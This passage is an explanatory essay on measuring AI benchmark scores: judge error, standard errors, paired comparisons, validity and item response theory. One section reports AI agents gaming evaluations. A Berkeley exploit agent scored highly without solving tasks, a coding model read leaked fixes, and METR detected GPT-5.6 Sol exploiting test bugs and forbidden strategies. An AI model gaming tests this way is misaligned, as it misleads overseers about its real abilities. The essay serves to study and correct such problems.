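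This method works even when the share of correct programs differs between the calibration set and the test. If half of the calibration programs are correct, the judge passes 64% of them, overestimating the share of correct programs by 14 points. Subtracting 14 points from A's 80%, as in the basic form of prediction-powered inference, would give 66%, well below the true 73.5%. Lee and colleagues' correction still gives 73.5%, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

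That assumption can fail too. The judge may be good at spotting errors in short programs and bad at spotting them in long ones. If so, the specificity estimated on the calibration set will be too high for a test with a larger share of long programs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy varies across the test, and proposes estimating its error rates separately for different groups of answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses estimated error rates in a statistical test of the model's score, designed to limit the rate of false positives.

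If the firm has to pay experts anyway, it might do better to have them grade the test directly. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a model judge equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers must be right more than about 85% of the time to be more useful than having people grade the test with the same effort. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, none of the seven judges they tried met the requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where judging is apparently easier, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

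### Passing without doing the task

The correction assumes that an incorrect answer passes by accident. An agent can also pass by interfering with the test or finding the answer in its surroundings. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to look for such weaknesses. It scored about 98% or more on seven of eight well-known agent benchmarks and 73% on the eighth, OSWorld, without solving any tasks. The researchers mainly blamed poor separation between the agent and the software that graded it.

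This shows that high scores were possible without the relevant skill, not that the leaderboard models got theirs this way. But real models sometimes exploit such flaws. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test environment accidentally contained the later fixes and the model read them.

Benchmark makers can repair many of these faults. In a follow-up paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), the Berkeley team found at least one major flaw in each of ten benchmarks. Up to three rounds of automated attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% in benchmarks whose basic design was sound. A much simpler check is to run an agent that does nothing. If it scores above zero, something is wrong with the grading. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that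 such an agent passed some tasks in tau-bench.

Evaluators who discover cheating still have to decide how to score it. If 20 of A's 160 passes came from reading hidden answers, there are three obvious choices:

- Count them as failures: 140 / 200 = 70%.
- Count them as successes: 160 / 200 = 80%.
- Leave those tasks out: 140 / 180 = 78%.

This choice made an enormous difference when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its successor appeared. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies, and it detected more of this from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The three ways of counting gave these results:

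| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Tasks left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol the same credit for finding the answers as for doing days of programming. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

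METR instead concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI progress that Sol's software and research skills weren't far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed runs depends partly on the harness.

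The best way to handle the firm's 20 disputed tasks is to remove the hidden answers and run A again. If A solves 12 of them, its score is 152 out of 200, or 76%, and the firm no longer has to guess what A would have done without the answers.

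## Calculating how uncertain a score is

Even on tasks with no hidden answers, A's score would probably change if the firm ran A again or drew another 200 tasks from its log. The firm has to decide which of these changes matter to its claim before it can say how uncertain the score is.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report from February 2026 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), makes this choice explicit. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar tasks that might have been in it. Benchmark accuracy is enough if the firm will only ever want 200 particular programs, but if the 200 tasks represent next year's work, the firm needs generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate.

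### Two standard errors for one score

Suppose A always solves 136 of the 200 tasks, never solves 16, and solves each of the other 48 half the time. On average it solves 136 + 24 = 160 tasks. If the set of tasks is fixed, only those 48 can change the score, and they behave like 48 coin tosses. The number of tasks A solves therefore varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(48 × 0.25) ≈ 3.5, which gives its benchmark accuracy a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

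More generally, let xᵢ be A's chance of solving task i. The variance of A's marks has two parts:

- Between-item variance is how much xᵢ differs from task to task. Here it is 0.10.
- Within-item variance is how much A's mark on the same task varies between runs, which is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). Here it is 0.06.

They add up to 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2, the usual variance for a pass rate of 80%. With n tasks and K runs of each task, the standard errors are

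benchmark accuracy: √(within / nK)

generalized accuracy: √(between / n + within / nK)

| Design | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | 0 | 2.2 points |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With one run, this gives 76.6% to 83.4% for A's benchmark accuracy and 74.5% to 85.5% for its generalized accuracy.

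Ten runs of the same 200 tasks and one run of 2,000 tasks both produce 2,000 answers, but the second is much more informative about A's performance on other tasks. If the firm happened to draw 142 tasks that A always solves instead of 136, the extra six would raise the score in every run, and repeating the run would not reveal this. Wrongly treating the answers from the ten runs as 2,000 separate observations would also give a standard error of 0.9 points, when the real one is 2.3.

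Most of these formulas are old, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought them together for language models, and much current practice comes from that paper. Even so, few of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review reported uncertainty when comparing models. Miller suggests repeating each question only until the within-item part is small compared with the between-item part. When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, an evaluator can often read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, which removes the within-item part altogether.

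Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers. At a temperature of zero, A would normally give the same answer every time, so it would either always or never solve each of its 48 uncertain tasks. This would turn the within-item variance into between-item variance, which reruns can't reduce. A's true average could also change, depending on how many of the 48 tasks it then solved.

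### What a statistical model of the answers adds

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual set of questions). They compared simple averages with a generalized linear mixed model, which analyzes all the answers together. In its simplest form, such a model uses the earlier formula for capabilities, P = σ(a(θ − b)), with the same slope a for every item, and treats the items' difficulties b as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. (Item response theory uses closely related equations.)

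On GPQA-Diamond, NIST shows that the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as the averages, with narrower intervals. The simple formula for a standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the marks by √n, was valid for generalized accuracy but gave intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of AI models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions, even though we can't tell from the data which would do better on new ones.

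The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But their answers to the same question were more consistent between runs on the penguin task than on the logic task, and their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore spend relatively more of it on new questions for the penguin task, and on reruns for the logic task.

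This extra information depends on extra assumptions. A's tasks in the example fall into three clumps (always solved, never solved and solved half the time), so a bell curve may describe them badly. The simplest statistical model also assumes that each task is equally hard for A and B, relative to their abilities, which would be wrong if A were good at databases and B at graphics. NIST says the narrower intervals are right when the statistical model is well specified, and that evaluators can partly check this from the data. A firm with two AI models and 200 tasks has much less data for such checks than NIST had with 22 AI models.

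### Whether A is really better than B

Suppose the firm knows only that A passed 80% and B 75%. The standard error of the difference combines both models' errors:

√(0.16/200 + 0.1875/200) ≈ 4.2 points

The 95% interval for A's lead of five points is therefore about −3 to +13 points. But A and B attempted the same tasks, so the firm can calculate the interval from the difference on each task. Suppose both solved 140, A alone solved 20, B alone solved 10, and neither solved the other 30. The difference is +1 on 20 tasks, −1 on 10 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 30/200 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The standard error is √(0.1475/200) ≈ 2.7 points, and the interval narrows to about −0.3 to +10.3 points.

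This paired comparison is more precise because A and B tend to fail the same tasks. An unusually difficult set of tasks lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when the firm subtracts one score from the other. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it needs no new answers, but someone must have kept or published the result for each task, since the totals aren't enough. If A had solved everything B solved plus ten more tasks, the interval would be about +2 to +8, and the firm could be fairly confident that A is better. If A and B had solved only 110 of the same tasks, the interval would be −4 to +14, slightly wider than the unpaired one.

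Even the paired interval barely includes zero. The 170 tasks on which A and B got the same mark can't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 30. If A and B were equally good, those 30 would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 10% of the time.

The firm could have found out beforehand that 200 tasks were too few. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks it takes to detect a difference δ between two models, which for one run per task comes to

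n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With a variance of 0.1475 and δ = 0.05, the firm needs about 460 tasks. With 200, it had about a 45% chance of detecting a true five-point lead. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

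Reruns help more when comparing A and B than when estimating A's accuracy alone. Suppose B's within-item variance is also 0.06. Then 0.12 of the 0.1475 comes from run-to-run variation and only 0.0275 from real differences in which tasks suit which model. Ten runs per task would reduce the total to 0.0275 + 0.012 = 0.0395, and the firm could detect a five-point lead with about 125 tasks. Reruns can't reduce the 0.0275, but most of the variation in difficulty between tasks, which they can't reduce for a single model either, has already canceled out in the comparison.

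### Related tasks count for less

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 tasks come in 40 groups of five, each group drawn from one program, and that A's marks within a group have a correlation of 0.3. For groups of m tasks with correlation ρ, the variance of the average goes up by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The standard error of A's generalized accuracy increases from 2.8 to 4.2 points, and the 200 tasks give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The ten leap-year tasks differed only in wording, so their correlation was 1 and together they gave only as much information as one task. When the firm compares A with B, it should use the correlation between the score differences within a group, which may be smaller.

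Allowing for groups of related questions can make a large difference in real benchmarks. Miller calculated errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased by only 10%. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of grade-school word problems from templates. A small model's average over 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

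The textbook factor isn't always accurate, though. By that factor, using fewer templates should have made the standard deviation 2.8 times as large, but in Qiu's held-out data it was about 3.5 times as large. The 100-template samples each included a large share of the available templates, so they varied less from one another than the formula assumes. When Qiu accounted for the limited supply, the predictions were within a few percent at the median.

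Evaluators can usually calculate the correction from their own results, as Miller does, but this fails when there are few groups. If all 40 tasks come from one code repository, evaluators can't tell from the results how much repositories differ. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations instead. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the effect for a typical new one. Although the correlation there is only about 0.04, 40 tasks split evenly between two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

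### Small benchmarks

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. The formula works badly for small benchmarks. If a model passes 19 of 20 tasks, it gives an interval of 85% to 105%, and if the model passes all 20, the interval has zero width.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for a pass rate p on n tasks is

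[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It collects all the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, and it never goes below 0% or above 100%. For 19 passes out of 20, it gives 76% to 99%. A's 160 out of 200 gives 73.9% to 85.0%, hardly different from the simple formula, so the correction costs nothing on a larger benchmark.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 19 correct answers out of 20, this also gives an interval of 76% to 99%. They extend the method to paired comparisons and grouped questions, where standard alternatives did badly in small samples. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that it does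 well on average. With other distributions, it generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the central limit theorem. Miller's formulas are fine for a benchmark with thousands of independent questions, but a benchmark with 20 tasks for each of ten skills should be treated as ten small benchmarks.

### Prompts and graders

If a firm uses one prompt and one LLM judge, another prompt or judge might have favored a different model. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for tests with human graders, can divide error among any number of sources, not just items and runs. The evaluator first runs a pilot, called a G study, that varies the items, runs, prompts and graders to estimate how much variance each contributes. The evaluator then uses those estimates to predict the error of untried designs, in a calculation called a D study.

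Suppose a pilot with several models finds these variances for differences between models:

- Items: 0.08, because different tasks suit different models.
- Prompts: 0.0004, because a prompt typically helps or hurts a particular model by about two points.
- Graders: 0.0009, because a grader typically favors or penalizes a particular model by about three points.
- Runs and everything else: 0.06.

The first and last look far larger, but the evaluator divides them by the number of tasks. A single grader's preference affects all 200 tasks, so it stays at its full size. The error variance of a model's score, relative to other models, is

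0.08/tasks + 0.0004/prompts + 0.0009/graders + 0.06/(tasks × runs)

| Tasks | Runs of each | Prompts | Graders | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.1 points |

The last design needs no more answers than the first, because the firm can divide the 200 tasks among five prompts and five graders, using the same division for every model. This reduces the error more than writing 800 extra tasks would. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that in benchmarks that use LLM judges, only extra judges, not extra items, reduce the effect of a judge's tendency to favor particular systems.

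The right calculation also depends on the decision. If a grader is equally harsh on every model, the ranking stays the same, so the formula above can leave that harshness out. But if the firm will deploy any model that scores at least 80%, the harshness could change whether a model passes, so the calculation has to include it. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) makes this distinction between relative and absolute reliability for scores that language models give to texts, and says that fixed thresholds require absolute reliability.

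A pilot with five graders gives only a rough estimate of how much graders differ. The theory also treats the five as a sample from all the graders the firm might have used. If they are all versions of one model, averaging their scores won't remove a bias they share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying whatever will vary in deployment, and treating the results as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule, because they depend on which prompts and judges are in the pilot.

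Variance shares are also easy to misread. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variation in its results to "pure repeat effects". Reruns may matter more than that, because a repeat effect seems to mean that a whole run goes better or worse than another. If a model gains ten questions by luck and loses ten others, the run's average doesn't change, and those differences probably end up in the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

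### Do errors multiply through an agent evaluation?

Evaluations of agents can have even more sources of error. One language model may write the tasks, another may play the customer whom the agent has to help, and a third may grade the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the losses at these stages multiply:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the tasks match the ideal set, V₂ is how well results with simulated users match results with real users, and V₃ is how well graders agree with an independent reference. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the "valid signal", 42% of it is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

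The warning is reasonable, but Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound and doesn't prove it. It is also unclear what the product of the three values would measure, because V₁ comes from a distance between distributions, while V₂ and V₃ are measures of agreement, which can be negative.

The product isn't necessarily an upper limit either. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are faulty and the grader marks 25 wrongly. If these problems are independent, about 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the tasks are both sound and correctly graded. If all 25 grading errors fall on faulty tasks, the share is 70%, and if they all fall on sound tasks, it is 45%. Caban says the real value may be below the estimated bound when models from one company handle every stage, because they share biases. That could happen, but shared weaknesses can also make errors fall on the same tasks, which would put the real value above the product.

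Caban's estimates for real benchmarks have problems too. For the retail tasks in tau-bench, V₁ is 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, a different part of the benchmark. For SWE-bench, V₁ is 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of the leaderboard, which isn't the same as finding 41% of the tasks invalid. Caban acknowledges that this finding, like those for two of the other benchmarks, is about grading. V₃ is missing for all five benchmark configurations in the analysis, so the formula hasn't produced a total for any of them. Three of the four benchmarks use fixed rules, such as unit tests, so there is no second grader to compare with, and nobody has published the figure for the fourth. No results support Caban's proposed cutoffs, such as redesigning an evaluation if the total is 0.30 or less.

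Caban cites a study in which an agent's success rate differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. An evaluator can treat the choice of model as another source of variance in a G study, by using several simulated customers and measuring how much the scores change. To find out whether all the simulators are wrong in the same direction, the evaluator also needs to run some of the tasks with real people and report the difference in percentage points.

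## Checking whether a score tracks the property it is named after

A firm could nearly eliminate random error from its score by using many tasks, prompts, graders and simulated customers, and still measure the wrong thing. A benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures, because its makers chose the name. A better check is to compare the score with scores on other tests. Tests of the same property should agree (convergent evidence), and agree more closely than tests of different properties do (discriminant evidence).

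### Separating a property from a format

Two tests may also agree just because they share a format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several properties by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. Suppose an evaluator gives 30 models four tests. Two are of reasoning and two are of refusing harmful requests. Each property has a multiple-choice test and a written test that an LLM judge grades. In the multiple-choice refusal test, the model picks which of four replies an assistant ought to send. These are the invented correlations:

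| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Refusal, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.35 | |
| Refusal, written | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The two reasoning tests correlate well (0.70) despite their different formats. The two refusal tests correlate only weakly (0.25), and the multiple-choice refusal test correlates much more strongly with the multiple-choice reasoning test (0.60). Picking the most responsible reply from a list may be an exam skill that a model can have without refusing when a user actually asks for help with a crime. Format alone also seems to matter, since the multiple-choice refusal test correlates less with written reasoning (0.35) than with multiple-choice reasoning.

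Noise could also explain a low correlation. If two tests measure exactly the same thing, their scores will have a correlation of about √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. Two refusal tests with reliabilities of 0.6 would have a correlation of only about 0.6. Noise alone could explain a correlation of 0.25 between two equally reliable tests only if their reliabilities were around 0.25. The evaluator can check the reliabilities by running the tests again.

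### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 model families. Nobody has tested every property in every format, as a full matrix would require, so the researchers instead gave a shared label to benchmarks whose makers claimed to measure similar things. They used four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, for 17 benchmarks, and seven safety labels, such as refusal and bias, for the other 39. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

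For the remaining 48, they calculated Spearman correlations between the benchmarks' rankings of the models. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Correlations among benchmarks labeled refusal, bias or safety detection (recognizing unsafe content) were frequently close to zero or negative.

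Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. Taking two benchmarks at a time, they fitted two versions of the usual formula for passing an item, with the same slope for every item. One version gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They scored each version's predictions of held-out answers by how often it ranked a success above a failure. If separate abilities predict much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

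| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge is no more useful than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. Consistent with this, model rankings on capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks with the same label, with the exception of summarization. A higher score on such a reasoning benchmark is therefore little evidence that a new model has improved in reasoning specifically.

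The clearest separation is between refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This is reassuring about the method, because researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks reward. The confidence intervals for all these gains are very narrow, but they come from resampling the items, so they don't show how much the gains would change with a different set of 53 models.

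Format had a large effect on how closely benchmarks agreed. Desai and colleagues found that gender-bias benchmarks agreed less with each other than with racial-bias benchmarks from the same makers, although two tests that both measure gender bias should agree more. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they also estimated how much a shared label and a shared format each added to the correlation between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers with exact matching, and free answers with an LLM judge), a shared format added 0.275 and a shared label 0.138. When they grouped all formats without an LLM judge together, the format effect rose to 0.526 and the label effect vanished. SGBench's multiple-choice refusal test, which is much like the invented one above, grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with written tests of refusal.

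Some benchmarks seem to be mislabelled. BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. One item reads roughly: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise this score by improving the model's reasoning, without making it less biased on other tests.

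Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, correlated with knowledge instead, but negatively. In this benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and its score worsens when its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger differences and so get a worse score. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, easily passed the same check, because its scores fit the over-refusal label much better than any capability label tried.

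The safety benchmarks may be sound even though they agree weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that the benchmarks' makers may have used different but valid definitions, like the clinic's two definitions of harmful advice, especially since safety can depend on the user and the setting. A good measure can also combine things that needn't go together. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs, including pulse and breathing, and a weak correlation between them would be no reason to discard it. But when benchmarks with the same label agree weakly, one can't substitute for another. Readers make that substitution when they take a single "bias" score as a measure of bias in general.

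### Safety scores that follow capability

In the same study, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The worry that safety benchmarks may largely measure capability goes back at least to *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues. Desai and colleagues report that it found many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score did. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

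Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on any one of four safety benchmarks. Up to 22 models took each benchmark. Only five completed AgentDojo, so most of the results concern the other three:

- R-Judge shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each was safe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
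- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

The table shows the top-scoring model on each benchmark, among the 18 models tested on all three. Higher scores indicate greater safety. The R-Judge column gives specificity, the share of harmless records that the model classified as harmless.

| | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
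| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks safest on AgentHarm and least safe on R-Judge. Both results could be right, because recognizing someone else's dangerous action is different from declining to take one. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of this small model's score may come from incompetence.

Whether a safety score follows capability can depend on how the evaluator calculates it. The correlation between R-Judge and MMLU was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they used specificity. R-Judge's official score is different again. It is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

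F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the evaluator gave equal weight to both kinds of record, the program would score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

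AgentHarm had the best convergent evidence. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, its correlation with a separate test of harmful requests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) was 0.72. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure how readily a model helps with harm, so the correlation supports a claim about harmful compliance, not about safety in general.

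Correlations across a small number of models can be very misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, which suggested that models better at avoiding false alarms were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

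### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores use very little of the response matrix. Item response theory (IRT) uses every cell. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a system with ability θ passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the formula used earlier for capabilities, written out in full. The slope a is the item's discrimination, and a model has a 50% chance of passing when θ equals the difficulty b. With θ = 1 and a = 1.5, a model has an 82% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. If a were 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and we would learn much less about the model from a pass or fail.

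The evaluator observes only passes and fails, so software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by finding the values that make the observed pattern most likely. The scale has no natural zero, so the average ability is usually set to 0. Models can then be compared even if they took different items. Suppose every item has a discrimination (a) of 1.5, model A passes 82% of items with difficulty 0, and model B passes 50% of items with difficulty 2. A's ability is 1 and B's is 2, so B is more able despite its lower score.

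IRT also shows which items are most useful to run. An item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about ability, where P is the system's chance of passing, so for a given a it gives the most when that chance is even. For the model with θ = 1, an item of difficulty 1 gives 0.56 and an item of difficulty 0 gives 0.34, so three items of difficulty 1 give about as much information as five of difficulty 0.

All this depends on three assumptions, and AI evaluations often violate them.

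The formula represents each system's ability as a single number, θ, so a model that is good at databases could get the same θ as one that is good at graphics.

Local independence requires that, among systems of equal ability, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. The ten leap-year tasks break this rule, but the software would treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence and could well report that they distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones extremely well.

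Estimating a, the steepness of the curve relating a model's ability to its chance of passing an item, requires results from enough unrelated systems. Suppose ten models attempt an item, and the five best pass while the five worst fail. The curve that fits best is a vertical step, so the estimate of a grows without limit. More models would normally reveal some exceptions. Adding ten fine-tuned copies of one model wouldn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

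### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, a large sample for AI but a small one for human testing. They checked their estimates by splitting the models into two halves, finding the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and measuring how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Only 28% remained for AdvBench and 38% for HarmBench, two tests of refusing harmful requests. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

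The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then looked for factors, hidden quantities that explain why the abilities rise and fall together. For example, a factor that has a correlation of 0.8 with one benchmark and 0.7 with another accounts for a correlation of 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) between them. A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the variation among 134 models and fitted the correlations badly. Three factors explained 77%, though the researchers couldn't clearly decide between two and three.

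| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

It makes sense to treat refusal strictness as a property, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at 0.89, and both correlate strongly and negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A developer who averages all eight scores counts refusal several times, and can raise the average with a model that refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

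The other two factors are harder to interpret. AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet AdvBench shares a factor with a health benchmark instead. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal, but it is grouped with a test of common misconceptions. The factors may partly reflect the graders, given Desai and colleagues' results on format and the fact that each factor has its own kind of grader (last column of the table). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not as validated constructs. An evaluator could test whether grading explains the factors by having one LLM judge regrade all the saved answers. If AdvBench then shared a factor with HarmBench, the "contextual harm" factor would have been mostly a result of how the answers were graded.

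The evidence for the practical gains is stronger. An adaptive test chooses each new item to suit its current estimate of the model's ability. With about ten items, it predicted the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with errors 18% to 34% smaller than ten random items gave. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A short test also has any fault of the full one, so if a benchmark measures something other than the property it is named after, ten well-chosen items from it will too.

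### A general factor, and what size has to do with it

Capability benchmarks give a much simpler picture than safety ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A model's chance of passing an item on benchmark k is then

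P = σ(a₁g + a₂sₖ − b)

where g is its general ability, sₖ is whatever extra it has on that benchmark, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the item depends on each. Two models with the same score on a mathematics benchmark can differ in both g and s. One may be strong in general, while the other is weaker but has had a lot of practice at mathematics.

Pairs of items were more strongly correlated than any of the six structures, including the preferred one, could explain, so local independence failed. Some of the more flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark names divide abilities correctly.

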